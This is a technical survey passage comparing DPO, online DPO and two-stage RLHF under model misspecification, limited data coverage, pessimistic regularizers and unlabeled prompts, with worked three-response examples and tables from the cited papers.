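Online DPO draws new pairs of responses from the policy during training and collects labels for them. Shi and colleagues show that it can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO even when the reward and policy classes match and both are wrong (Proposition 7).

The example keeps the midpoint features and sets the rewards of a, b and c to 24, 12 and 0, with β = 1 and x limited to between −4 and 4. Ordinary DPO sees all three pairs equally often. Annotators nearly always prefer b to c, but any policy that favors a over b must also put c above b, so this pair pulls x back toward zero. DPO settles at x of about 1.5, where the policy chooses a with probability 0.59 and has a value of 15.6. RLHF returns the same policy. Online DPO draws b less often as the policy moves toward a, so the pair of b and c nearly disappears from its data. It reaches the limit of x = 4,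 where a has probability 0.87 and the value is 20.3.

RLHF gets no new labels in this comparison. A reward model refitted to the same newly labeled pairs as online DPO would fit the same function and should gain as much. The proposition therefore shows the value of new labels, which either method could collect.

Proposition 4 shows that online DPO can fail when only the policy class is wrong. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, β = 1 and the same limit on x, RLHF goes to the limit and has a value of 9.9, while both versions of DPO keep the uniform policy, which has a value of 8.0. Online DPO fails here even when it draws pairs with the PILAF sampler, which Shi and colleagues take from earlier work because it brings the DPO gradient close to the gradient of the true value.

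The failure depends on the size of the rewards. Let R be the reward of the two good responses. For small x, the true value rises as x moves away from zero if β is below R/3. Expanding the online DPO gradient around x = 0 shows that it pushes x away from zero only if

β < (4/3) (σ(R) − ½).

The right-hand side can't exceed 2/3 for any R, because a win probability can't exceed 1. At R = 12, RLHF moves when β is below 4 and online DPO moves only when β is below 0.67, so at β = 1 only RLHF moves. The original example has R = 1 and β = 0.1, which is below both thresholds (0.33 for RLHF and 0.31 for online DPO). Online DPO therefore leaves the uniform policy once sampling noise disturbs the exact tie at x = 0, and it continues to x of about 20, the policy that RLHF returns. Proposition 4 proves only that online DPO fails to bridge the gap in some environment, although Shi and colleagues summarize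 it as showing that online DPO cannot do so.

Their Theorem 2 gives the general form of this dependence. With the PILAF sampler, the online DPO gradient equals the gradient of the true penalized value plus an error, and the bound on that error grows with the reward range and with how badly the implicit reward fits. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every implicit reward difference is within 0.1 of the truth, the relative error on each pair is at most 0.05. If rewards lie between 0 and 4 and the differences are within 1 of the truth, the bound is about 14, which is too large to be useful.

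### The mix of pairs in the dataset

The troublesome pair in Proposition 7 is an instance of a more general problem. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, show that DPO with unlimited data performs a weighted projection. Among the implicit rewards that the policy class can express, DPO finds the one that minimizes

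Σ (number of comparisons of the pair) × KL( true win probability ‖ predicted win probability ),

where the sum runs over pairs. If the class contains the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the weights don't matter. Otherwise the weights determine which pairs DPO fits well and which it sacrifices.

Their example again has one prompt and a uniform reference policy. The rewards of a, b and c are 2, 3 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Most of the comparisons are between a and c. Annotators prefer a, so DPO raises θ, and this lowers the probability of b, the best response. Gopalan and colleagues make the argument for large β, but this policy class is log-linear, so the calculation can be done exactly at any β. At β = 1:

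| Comparisons in the data | Probability of b | Mean true reward | Penalized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, only a against c | 0.09 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, only a against b | 0.51 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, only b against c | 0.87 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| DPO, all pairs equally | 0.48 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.66 | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With mostly a–c data, DPO produces a policy with lower true reward than the one it started from. RLHF can't do this if its reward model is correct. The reference policy belongs to the policy class and has zero KL penalty, so any policy with a higher penalized value must have at least as much true reward. RLHF with a reward model restricted to the same single feature would lose this guarantee and return the same policy as DPO.

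Gopalan and colleagues call the earlier example by Shi and colleagues degenerate because of its symmetry. In that earlier example, DPO never does worse than the reference policy, and at large β RLHF also stays at the reference policy. In the example by Gopalan and colleagues, the gap between RLHF and DPO persists at large β, where RLHF sets θ to about −1/(2β), a step toward b.

The reversal requires an unusual dataset. Gopalan and colleagues describe the two responses in each pair as draws from the reference policy, and a uniform reference policy would produce all three pairs equally often. In that case, DPO improves on the reference policy, as the fourth row shows. But skewed counts are plausible when the comparisons come from other models, as they often do in public preference datasets.

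Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free parameter δ to each response's implicit reward to account for the part of the reward that the policy class can't express. To keep δ from accounting for the whole reward, AuxDPO requires δ to be uncorrelated, under the reference policy, with the gradient of log π. In the example, this forces a and b to have the same δ. The three true rewards then split exactly into a policy part with βθ = −½ and a remainder. The mix of pairs no longer affects this split, as long as the data include enough pairs to determine both parts. The resulting θ agrees with RLHF's only for large β. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives a mean reward of 2.20, against 2.42 for RLHF.

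The version of AuxDPO for real datasets has two free variables per comparison, which make up a vector δ with 2n entries, and it replaces the requirement with a penalty computed from the data. Gopalan and colleagues note that n is typically much smaller than the number of policy parameters. The 2n gradients are then likely to be linearly independent, in which case only δ = 0 satisfies the requirement exactly and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Any benefit over DPO then comes from enforcing the requirement loosely, which the population theory does not cover.

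AuxDPO did better than DPO in the paper's experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each, was 25.4% before training. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. With training data from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The other baselines were two variants of DPO, so these experiments don't measure whether AuxDPO achieves its purpose of getting closer to two-stage RLHF.

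### Can a smaller KL weight remove DPO's error?

Nika and colleagues reach a conclusion more favorable to DPO. They suppose that some linear reward is within ε_app of the true reward for every prompt and response. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds on the unregularized gap are

RLHF (Theorem 6.1): D + Λ_R √(d_R/n) + 2ε_app,

DPO (Theorem 6.2): D + Λ_P d_P/(βn) + min{ 2ε_app, β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*) },

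where π_θ* is the best log-linear approximation to π*. More data can't reduce the 2ε_app in the RLHF bound. Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can reduce its own extra term by taking β of order 1/√n, provided that the divergence stays bounded.

The argument depends on what they assume about π*. At the start of their analysis of this case, they assume that π* is log-linear. The divergence is then zero, and DPO has no extra error to remove. With a log-linear reference policy, the closed form also implies that

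r* = β(θ* − θ_μ) · ψ + a constant for each prompt.

The true reward must therefore be linear in the policy features, apart from constants that comparisons can't detect. Aside from those constants, it can be nonlinear in the reward features, as the two theorems also assume, only if the policy has features that the reward model lacks. The theorems thus describe the case where only the reward class is wrong, which favors DPO by construction. There is no obvious reason why human judgments should be exactly linear in a policy's features but not in a reward model's.

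Suppose instead that π* is not log-linear. By the identity behind the DPO proof, the regularized gap of π_θ* is β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*). As β falls to zero, this gap approaches the difference in true reward between an optimal policy and the best log-linear policy. The limit is zero only if log-linear policies can come arbitrarily close to choosing a best response for every prompt. In the three-response example they can, and the gap shrinks like β log 2. No log-linear policy can give c a probability above 1/3, so if c were the only good response, the gap would approach 2/3.

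Even when the best log-linear policy improves as β falls, DPO need not find it. In the three-response example, with unlimited data:

| KL weight β | Regularized gap of the best log-linear policy | Regularized gap of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.293 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.329 |

DPO returns the uniform policy at every β, and its gap roughly doubles as β falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Theorem 6.2 therefore can't hold if π* lies outside the policy class and π_θ* is its best approximation within the class.

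Even where the theorem applies, DPO loses its 1/n rate as β shrinks, just as it does when the reward is linear. At β = 1/√n, the estimation term is d_P/√n, so with 100 policy features the bound is uninformative until n exceeds 10,000.

RLHF's lasting error can also exceed 2ε_app. That bound would follow if the fitted reward approached the best linear approximation, but the weighted projection shows that the limit depends on which pairs are compared. For example, let a, b and c have a single reward feature equal to 1, 0.05 and 0, and true rewards 0.5, 0 and 0.02. A weight of 0.5 comes within 0.025 of every reward, so Theorem 6.1 allows a lasting error of at most 0.05. Suppose annotators compare only b with c and choose c slightly more often, while any positive weight predicts b. Nika and colleagues require rewards between 0 and 1, which rules out negative weights, so with enough data the fitted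 weight is zero and stage two returns the reference policy. If that policy is uniform and β = 0.05, the regularized gap is 0.27. Λ_R is 20 here, so the sampling term still vanishes as n grows and doesn't explain why the gap exceeds 0.05.

Shi and colleagues give a bound that avoids this problem by replacing ε_app with the trained reward model's largest error in reward differences. The corresponding DPO bound uses the error of the implicit reward. Computing either error requires knowing r*, but both account for which pairs the annotators compared.

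### Controlled experiments with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 question-and-answer samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about response safety. An existing reward model for harmlessness served as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 prompts, evaluated on 2,000 and repeated each run with three random seeds.

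Both methods differed from their standard forms. DPO was the online version, with exact Bradley–Terry probabilities from the true reward as labels. RLHF used a more stable procedure in place of PPO. It draws pairs from the current policy and minimizes the squared difference between each pair's reward difference and its implicit reward difference.

One experiment tested the case where both model classes are right. It gave RLHF the true reward, trained the whole policy and multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 or 4. RLHF's advantage grew with the multiplier. Both procedures use the same reward and the same kind of pairs here, so the advantage comes from the loss. RLHF's loss uses reward differences directly, while DPO's uses win probabilities, which barely change once a difference is large. The threshold calculation for online DPO predicts the same pattern.

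To weaken the policy class, Shi and colleagues froze the first half of the network's layers, and RLHF did better than DPO. To weaken the reward class, they trained only a scoring head and the last layer block on safety comparisons, and DPO did better. DPO also did better with both restrictions, which they attribute to the weak reward model.

These results agree with the theory in direction, but DPO had another advantage in the weak-reward runs besides a richer model class. It received labels from the true reward on fresh responses throughout training, while RLHF relied on a reward model trained once on a fixed set of human-labeled comparisons. DPO would probably do better under those conditions even if the reward class were adequate. The weak-policy runs are the cleaner test because both methods had access to the true reward. However, freezing layers does not guarantee that π* lies outside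 the class, nor does training the whole network guarantee that it lies inside.

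## How much of the response space must the preference data cover?

Annotators see only a small share of the responses a model could write, and the fitted reward must extrapolate to the rest. The factors Λ_R and Λ_P in the error bounds are a strict measure of this risk, because they are large whenever the data cover any feature direction poorly, even one that no sensible policy would use. Several papers study whether data that cover one good policy well could be enough. A common claim is that such data are nearly enough for two-stage RLHF, while DPO needs data that cover the whole response space.

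### Covering every direction or covering one policy

As before, M is the average of ΔΔᵀ over the recorded pairs, where Δ is a pair's feature difference. Global coverage means that the smallest eigenvalue of M is well above zero.

Single-policy coverage concerns one policy π. Let u_π be the average features of its responses and u_μ those of the reference policy's responses. The number

κ(π) = √( (u_π − u_μ) · M⁻¹ (u_π − u_μ) )

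is small when the recorded pairs differ a lot along the direction in which π departs from μ. In the earlier dataset with 99 politeness pairs and one length pair, a policy that raises average politeness by 0.5 has κ = 0.5. A policy that raises average length by 0.5 has κ = 5.

When λ is negligible, Λ is the largest value of √(v · M⁻¹v) over all unit vectors v, so it is 10 for this dataset whichever policy is of interest.

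The RLHF proof by Nika and colleagues uses Λ_R only in its last step. Before that, it bounds the regularized gap by the error on the recorded pairs times at most κ(π*) + κ(π̂), where π̂ is the policy that RLHF returns. The first term requires coverage of π* alone. The second is harder to control because π̂ depends on the data and moves toward responses whose rewards the model overestimates. Without more information, the only safe bound on κ(π̂) is its largest value over all policies. The DPO proof bounds the weight error in all directions, so it needs global coverage too. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that poor coverage remains a problem for both methods and do not try to fix it.

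Λ is slightly too strict, because a direction along which no two responses to a prompt differ does not matter. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The data contain only the first two, so every recorded difference lies along (1, −1) and M has a zero eigenvalue. The third response differs from the second along that same direction, so comparing the first two also determines the reward of the third. (Song and colleagues intend the third response to be the best, but their printed reward weights, 10 and 1, make the first one best. Swapping the weights fixes the example.)

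One simulation had 100 responses with 16 features, and its 10,000 comparisons involved only 50 of them. Both the two-stage method and DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered the average probability of the preferred responses in the data.

When every response has its own feature, a comparison provides no information about other responses, and coverage becomes a matter of probabilities. A standard measure is

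C(π) = the average of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over responses drawn from π.

A policy that always gives one response y has C = 1/μ(y|x). This is 2 if μ produces y with probability 1/2, and a million if the probability is one in a million. Global coverage means that C is moderate for every policy, while single-policy coverage requires this only for one good policy.

### A response that wins its only comparison

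Suppose a prompt has three responses, a, b and c, with one feature each. The true rewards are 1 for a and 0 for b and c. The reference policy produces a and b 49.5% of the time each and c 1% of the time. Annotators compare a with b 100 times, and a wins 73. They compare c with b once, and c wins, which had a 50% chance because their true rewards are equal.

The fitted reward of a is 0.995 above that of b. The fitted reward of c has no finite value, as with any response that wins all its comparisons. Let L be the lead of c over b that training has reached. Both methods return the same policy at a given L:

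| Lead L of c over b | Probability of c at β = 0.1 | Probability of c at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.98 |

The KL penalty delays the failure. Response c becomes more likely than a once its fitted reward exceeds a's by β log(μ(a)/μ(c)), which is 0.39 at β = 0.1 and 1.95 at β = 0.5. With full training, L grows without limit and both methods put nearly all probability on c. The average true reward is then 0, compared with 0.495 under the reference policy.

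If c had lost its comparison, its fitted reward would have fallen without limit and the policy would have avoided it. Underestimating the reward of a poor response like c is harmless, but overestimating it makes the policy more likely to produce that response.

Limiting the rewards to between 0 and 1 caps L at 1 and gives c a probability of 0.02, but that probability is low only because a has a high fitted reward. If a had won 65 of its 100 comparisons, its fitted reward would be 0.62, and c would get a probability of 0.48 at β = 0.1 even with the limit.

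Preference datasets for language models commonly compare each response only once, so every winner is in the same position as c. Shared features keep a winner's estimated reward finite, but a network with enough parameters can fit each winner separately.

### What is proved for DPO on a fixed dataset?

Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is enough for DPO and claim that it is also necessary. Global coverage means that π(y|x)/μ(y|x) is at most C_glo for every policy π, prompt x and response y. If the implicit reward has mean squared error ε on responses from μ, the regularized gap is at most of order C_glo√ε (Theorem 4.1).

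Proposition 4.1 supports the necessity claim with an example of three responses, the third of which μ never produces. A DPO policy can have implicit rewards that are too low by √ε on the first two responses and give the remaining probability to the third. Its KL divergence from μ is then infinite, so its penalized value is minus infinity.

The third response gets a probability of 1 − exp(−√ε/β), or 0.095 when √ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, this lowers the true reward by at most 0.095, and the reduction vanishes as ε shrinks. The loss is therefore infinite only because it includes the KL penalty.

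The construction also requires a response with probability exactly zero under μ, but a log-linear or softmax reference policy gives every response positive probability. If μ gives the third response a probability of e^(−100), which is realistic for a long text, the leak adds a large but finite KL penalty of about 0.9 at β = 0.1.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, reach a more favorable result. They treat DPO and its relatives as loss minimization on a fixed dataset and ask how close the returned policy π̂ is to a benchmark policy, which is π* for DPO under the Bradley–Terry model. Their condition requires the data to cover only that policy. For every reward in the class, the mean squared reward error on responses from π* must be at most a constant C times the error on responses from the data. In the linear case, this compares the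 feature covariance under π* with that of the data.

The paper's proof bounds KL(π* ‖ π̂) by a term of order √(Cε′/c) plus a term for the normalizing sums, where ε′ is the excess loss and c is the curvature of the loss. If ε′ is of order √(d/n), which the paper treats as typical, √ε′ falls only as n^(−1/4). In a correctly specified logistic regression, ε′ is of order d/n, so √ε′ falls as n^(−1/2).

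This is consistent with Song and colleagues' result because Agarwal and colleagues also assume that |log π(y|x)| is at most R/4 for every response and every policy in the class, for some range R. The benchmark therefore gives every response a probability of at least e^(−R/4). If the data cover the benchmark with constant C, they cover every response with constant C·e^(R/4), which is global coverage with a constant exponential in R.

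They also measured how large R gets. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge the results. DPO improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. IPO, a variant that uses a squared loss, peaked at about the same time and stayed there. At the end of training, the log-ratio difference between the two responses in a pair averaged 73 for DPO and 5 for IPO. With R = 73, e^(R/4) is about 84 million.

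At the β of 0.1 that they used for DPO, a log-ratio difference of 73 is an implicit reward difference of 7.3, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 99.9%. That is far more certain than people's judgments of summaries are likely to be. The same thing happens with c in the three-response example, but here it happens across a whole dataset.

### Is two-stage RLHF exempt?

Song and colleagues argue that RLHF needs less coverage because its second stage penalizes the KL divergence on the policy's own responses. If every fitted reward lies between −R′ and R′, the returned policy's KL divergence from μ is at most 2R′/β (Lemma 4.1). Theorem 4.2 then replaces C_glo with C_KL, the largest ratio π/μ among policies within that divergence of μ.

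C_KL need not be much smaller than C_glo. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the allowed divergence is 20. If μ again gives a response probability e^(−100), a policy that gives it probability 0.2 and otherwise follows μ has a divergence of about 20. C_KL is therefore at least 0.2 · e^100, a fifth of the global ratio for that response. Song and colleagues note that a bounded divergence allows exponentially large ratios, so they assume that C_KL is reasonably small.

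If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the closed form gives a better bound: for any response, π̂ is at most e^(1/β) times μ, or about 22,000 times μ at β = 0.1. This is much less than e^100, but guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would still require fitted rewards with a typical error of about 0.000005.

RLHF's better bound comes from limiting the reward. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the counterexample for DPO also applies to RLHF if the reward model can output unbounded values. They consider this unrealistic because developers clip or normalize rewards, and Zhao and colleagues make the same argument for explicit reward models. If both methods use the same features and the same limit, they need the same coverage.

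### Three forms of pessimism

A pessimistic method treats uncertainty about a reward as a reason to avoid the response. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed such a method for linear rewards. The two-stage version below measures everything relative to μ, because comparisons determine only differences. It fits ω̂ by maximum likelihood as usual and then picks the policy with the highest score

ω̂ · (u_π − u_μ) − γκ(π),

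where γ is of order √(d/n) and large enough that, with high probability, the fitted improvement of any policy over μ is within γκ(π) of the true one. The score is then a lower limit on the true improvement. Since π̂ has the highest score, its true improvement is at least the score of any comparison policy π_c, which is at least the true improvement of π_c minus 2γκ(π_c). Therefore

V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ 2γκ(π_c).

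The bound no longer depends on the coverage of π̂, so it requires only single-policy coverage, and its rate is 1/√n. It also holds for π_c = μ, where κ = 0, so the method does no worse than the reference policy whenever the limits hold.

In the three-response example, the standard error of c's reward after one comparison is at least 2, twice the reward range. Fitted rewards are limited to 1, so subtracting two standard errors leaves at most −3 for c. The same calculation leaves 0.54 for a, so the method picks a.

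*Principled Reinforcement Learning* is limited to linear rewards. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a pessimistic algorithm competes with a target policy if the data cover that policy. Song and colleagues call this algorithm computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models.

**A supervised loss.** Zhihan Liu, Miao Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO. The method maximizes

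α · E_μ[ β log π(y|x) ] + the average DPO log-likelihood,

where E_μ is the average over responses from μ. It is a direct method and needs no reward model.

The extra term is pessimistic because it favors rewards under which policies can improve little on μ. If π is proportional to μ · exp(r/β), where r is the implicit reward, then E_μ[β log π] is, up to a constant, the average of r under μ minus β log Z. The quantity β log Z is the highest penalized value that any policy can reach under r. Among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, the method therefore picks one of the least optimistic.

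With one feature per response, setting the derivative with respect to c's reward to zero gives

π(c) ≤ μ(c) + (number of comparisons that c won)/(αn).

In the three-response example with α = β = 0.1, the bound is 0.11. Solving the problem exactly, with no limit on the rewards, gives probability 0.04 to c and 0.96 to a.

Explicit pessimism chooses the policy with the highest value under its worst plausible reward. The supervised term reverses the order and chooses the reward under which the best policy has the lowest value. The two problems have the same solution if the set of rewards is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. Linear rewards with a cap on the weights satisfy this condition. With α of order 1/√n, the method then has a 1/√n rate and needs only single-policy coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*,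 show that the guarantee fails without convexity, and they consider the condition unrealistic for language models.

**Chi-squared regularization.** Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty by one based on C(π), which equals the chi-squared divergence from μ up to a constant and a factor. Suppose h is the error of the fitted reward, with mean square ε under μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average size under π is at most √(C(π)ε). With a penalty of βC(π), the most that reward error can contribute to the score of any policy is

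√(C(π)ε) − βC(π) ≤ ε/(4β),

however poorly the data cover that policy. A KL penalty is too weak for this. For a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response, with √ε = 0.01, the possible reward error is 10. The KL penalty at β = 0.1 is 1.4, and the penalty based on C(π) is 100,000.

The method can run in two stages, first fitting an ordinary reward model and then optimizing the policy with the new penalty. Huang and colleagues also derive a direct version, χPO, which changes one line of DPO. It replaces log z, where z = π/μ, with z + log z, and clips the difference in this quantity between the two responses in each pair. The log z term comes from a small KL penalty, which they keep because the policy could otherwise give a response zero probability, and the change of variables would fail.

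Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that the policy class contains the best policy for the new penalty and that the implicit rewards are bounded. With a suitable β, the shortfall in true reward from any policy π_c is then at most of order

√( C(π_c) · log|Π| / n ),

times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The suitable β depends on C(π_c), which nobody knows. A β of order 1/√n chosen without that knowledge gives C(π_c) in place of its square root.

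They illustrate the difference with four responses. Under μ, a safe response has probability ½ and reward ½. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, and a filler response has the rest. The reward class contains just two functions, and each gives a reward of 1 to a different rare response and 0 to everything else but the safe one. With a probability of about 13%, neither rare response appears in the n comparisons, so both functions fit equally well and the learner may return the wrong one. For n = 10,000, the resulting policies have these shortfalls in true reward from the safe response:

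| KL weight β (also the weight on the chi-squared penalty) | KL penalty: probability of the wrong rare response | KL penalty: shortfall | Chi-squared penalty: probability of the wrong rare response | Chi-squared penalty: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.0003 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.038 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

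The chi-squared penalty is safe at small β, but at large β it keeps the policy too close to μ. The KL penalty can still work here if β is chosen well, since β = 1/log n, or 0.11, gives a shortfall of about 0.01. To show that it fails at every β, Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction, given in an appendix. The KL columns apply to both DPO and two-stage RLHF, because the two methods fit the same reward and use the same penalty.

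### New samples during training

Song and colleagues propose a different remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates the penalty on responses drawn from the current policy. It needs these fresh samples but no new labels or reward model. If training keeps the divergence at or below 2R′/β, the regularized gap is at most of order C_KL√ε, as for RLHF with bounded rewards (Theorem D.1). Since ε is of order 1/n, this bound shrinks at a rate of 1/√n.

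In experiments by Song and colleagues, HyPO improved on DPO. On TL;DR with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from the reference fell from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. They note that HyPO's win rate was still lower than those published for PPO.

They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. The HyPO run also had a length penalty, so the chat results do not isolate the effect of the KL term. One epoch of HyPO took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO.

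HyPO's penalty does not prevent the failure in the three-response example. Its largest value there is log(1/0.01), about 4.6, which the policy reaches by always giving c. This is well within the allowed divergence of 20. With the weight of 0.0001 that Song and colleagues used for summarization, raising c's reward from 1 to a very large value increases the average log-likelihood by 0.003 and the weighted penalty by 0.0004. The supervised term of Zhihan Liu and colleagues stops the policy from always giving c because it falls without limit as the probability of a goes to zero.

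Collecting new labels addresses the problem more directly. Once the policy starts to favor c, annotators compare c with other responses, and those comparisons correct the error. In the two-round scheme of Zhao and colleagues, the reference policy's coverage affects only the size of the first round.

### Does DPO need more coverage than RLHF?

The methods differ in what they add to maximum likelihood, and the table lists what each addition buys:

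| Method | Form | What the data must cover | Proven rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood with a KL penalty | RLHF or DPO | Every direction | Λ√(d/n) |
| Pessimistic reward (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao) | Two-stage | The comparison policy | κ√(d/n) |
| DPO with a supervised loss (Zhihan Liu and colleagues) | Direct | The comparison policy, if the rewards form a convex set | 1/√n |
| Chi-squared penalty (Huang and colleagues) | Two-stage or direct | The comparison policy | √(C/n) |
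| HyPO (Song and colleagues) | Direct, with unlabeled samples | Every policy within a KL limit | C_KL/√n |

The rates omit factors that are exponential in the reward range. The first and last rows bound the regularized gap, and the others bound the shortfall in true reward.

Pessimism reduces the coverage requirement for both RLHF and DPO, but a KL penalty alone does not. The claim that only DPO needs global coverage therefore rests on comparing DPO with no limit on its implicit reward to RLHF with a limit on its reward. RLHF has another advantage when the features differ, because its second stage samples from the policy and measures the KL penalty on the responses the policy produces. DPO evaluates its policy only on recorded responses, so probability can shift to other responses without changing the loss.

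Global coverage also matters less as n grows. In the large-sample formula for the regularized gap, tr(I⁻¹C)/(2βn), C is the feature covariance under π*, so a poorly covered direction adds to the gap only to the extent that the features vary along it under π*. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, π* gives c a probability below one in a million, so uncertainty about c adds almost nothing to the gap.

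The formula applies only once the error in every response's reward is small enough for the KL penalty to limit its effect on the policy, which requires a minimum amount of data on each response. At β = 0.1, if annotators had compared c with b ten times, c would still have received about half the probability or more in 5% of datasets. With twenty comparisons, this would have happened in 0.6% of datasets. When pairs come from μ, collecting twenty comparisons that involve c takes about 1,000 pairs. For a response that μ produces one time in a million, it takes about 10 million.

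## Do unlabeled prompts help the two-stage method?

Preference labels cost money, but prompts are almost free. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) cites lmsys-chat-1m, a dataset of a million prompts from real users with no preference labels. A reward model can score responses to any of these prompts, so stage two of RLHF can train on m unlabeled prompts as well as the n labeled ones. Plain DPO can't use the unlabeled prompts because its loss requires a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes a setup in which PPO has its own set of prompts for training the policy, while DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs.

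An unlabeled prompt contains no information about the true reward. It can only help stage two turn the fitted reward r̂ into a policy, so its value depends on how much error that step introduces.

### When extra prompts change nothing

For any set of prompts, the stage-two objective is the average of

β log Z(x) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π̂(·|x) ),

where π̂ is proportional to μ · exp(r̂/β) and Z(x) is its normalizing sum. If the policy class contains π̂, as it does with shared features, π̂ maximizes every term separately. Adding a million prompts adds a million terms that are already at their maximum, and the solution stays the same.

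Stage two needs enough prompts to determine the policy weights. Two weight vectors give the same policy on a prompt if their difference is orthogonal to every feature difference between that prompt's responses, so a prompt with Y responses fixes the weights in at most Y − 1 directions. With shared features, these feature differences include those between the responses that annotators compared. So if the comparisons determine the reward weights, the n labeled prompts already determine the policy weights, and RLHF returns the same policy as DPO for any number m of unlabeled prompts.

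If the comparisons leave some reward weights undetermined, r̂ is arbitrary in those directions. Extra prompts make the policy follow r̂ there too, which is no improvement.

### The prompt term in the RLHF bound

The RLHF bound of Nika and colleagues includes a √(1/n) term, from their Lemma A.2, for optimizing stage two on the labeled prompts alone. Adding m unlabeled prompts from the same distribution would replace n with n + m in this term.

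Unlabeled prompts would not change the other term in the bound, Λ_R√(d_R/n), because it depends on labels. With 100 reward features and the best possible coverage, Λ_R is 5. Ignoring constants, the reward term is then 50/√n and the prompt term is 1/√n, so unlimited unlabeled prompts would lower the bound by about 2%.

However, for the returned policy, the lemma multiplies the prompt term by √(1 + β(2B + log Y)), where B is the cap on the policy weights. Hoeffding's inequality gives a deviation proportional to the range of the averaged values, so a factor of this kind belongs outside the square root. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log Y is about 1,080. At β = 0.1, the lemma's factor is about 10, but the proof's bound on the penalized value is above 200. With the factor corrected, the prompt term would be larger than the reward term, and unlabeled prompts would look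 valuable.

Unlabeled prompts would look valuable only because the bound is loose. The proof assumes that the policy class contains π̂, whose penalized value at a prompt is β log Z(x). This value is between 0 and 1 if the rewards are, regardless of the number of responses. The prompt term is unnecessary if stage two returns π̂.

Unlabeled prompts do remove the need to split the comparisons between the two stages, because fresh prompts meet the theorem's independence requirement.

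### Three cases where extra prompts help

**The policy class is richer than the reward class.** Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts, each with two responses, whose true rewards are 1 and 0. The reference policy is uniform and β = 0.5. The reward model has a single feature, which marks the better response on every prompt, while the policy has separate weights for each prompt. Annotators compare the two responses once on each of 100 prompts.

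The reward model pools the 100 comparisons. DPO has to learn each prompt from a single comparison, and with full training it always gives the winner, which is the worse response 27% of the time. The average regularized gaps are:

| Method | 100 labeled prompts | 900 other prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| RLHF, stage two on labeled prompts | 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
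| RLHF, stage two on all prompts | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Here the unlabeled prompts provide nearly all of the benefit, because this policy cannot generalize from one prompt to another. A log-linear policy with d_P shared weights can, so it depends less on unlabeled prompts, and adding more stops helping once the prompts determine all of its weights.

**The policy class is too small.** Suppose the policy has only one weight and must give response a the same probability on every prompt. Response a is better than response b by 1 on 70% of prompts and worse by 1 on the other 30%. The reward model has a feature for each kind of prompt. Let D be the average of r̂(a) − r̂(b) over the prompts in stage two. The best policy has π(a) = σ(D/β). The true value of D is 0.4, which gives π(a) = 0.69 at β = 0.5.

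Label noise adds a variance of about 5.1/n to D's error, and the chance mix of prompts in the sample adds 0.84/n. Unlimited unlabeled prompts remove only the second term, which reduces the variance about as much as collecting one sixth more comparisons would. They don't remove the error from the small policy class, whose best member has a regularized gap of 0.18.

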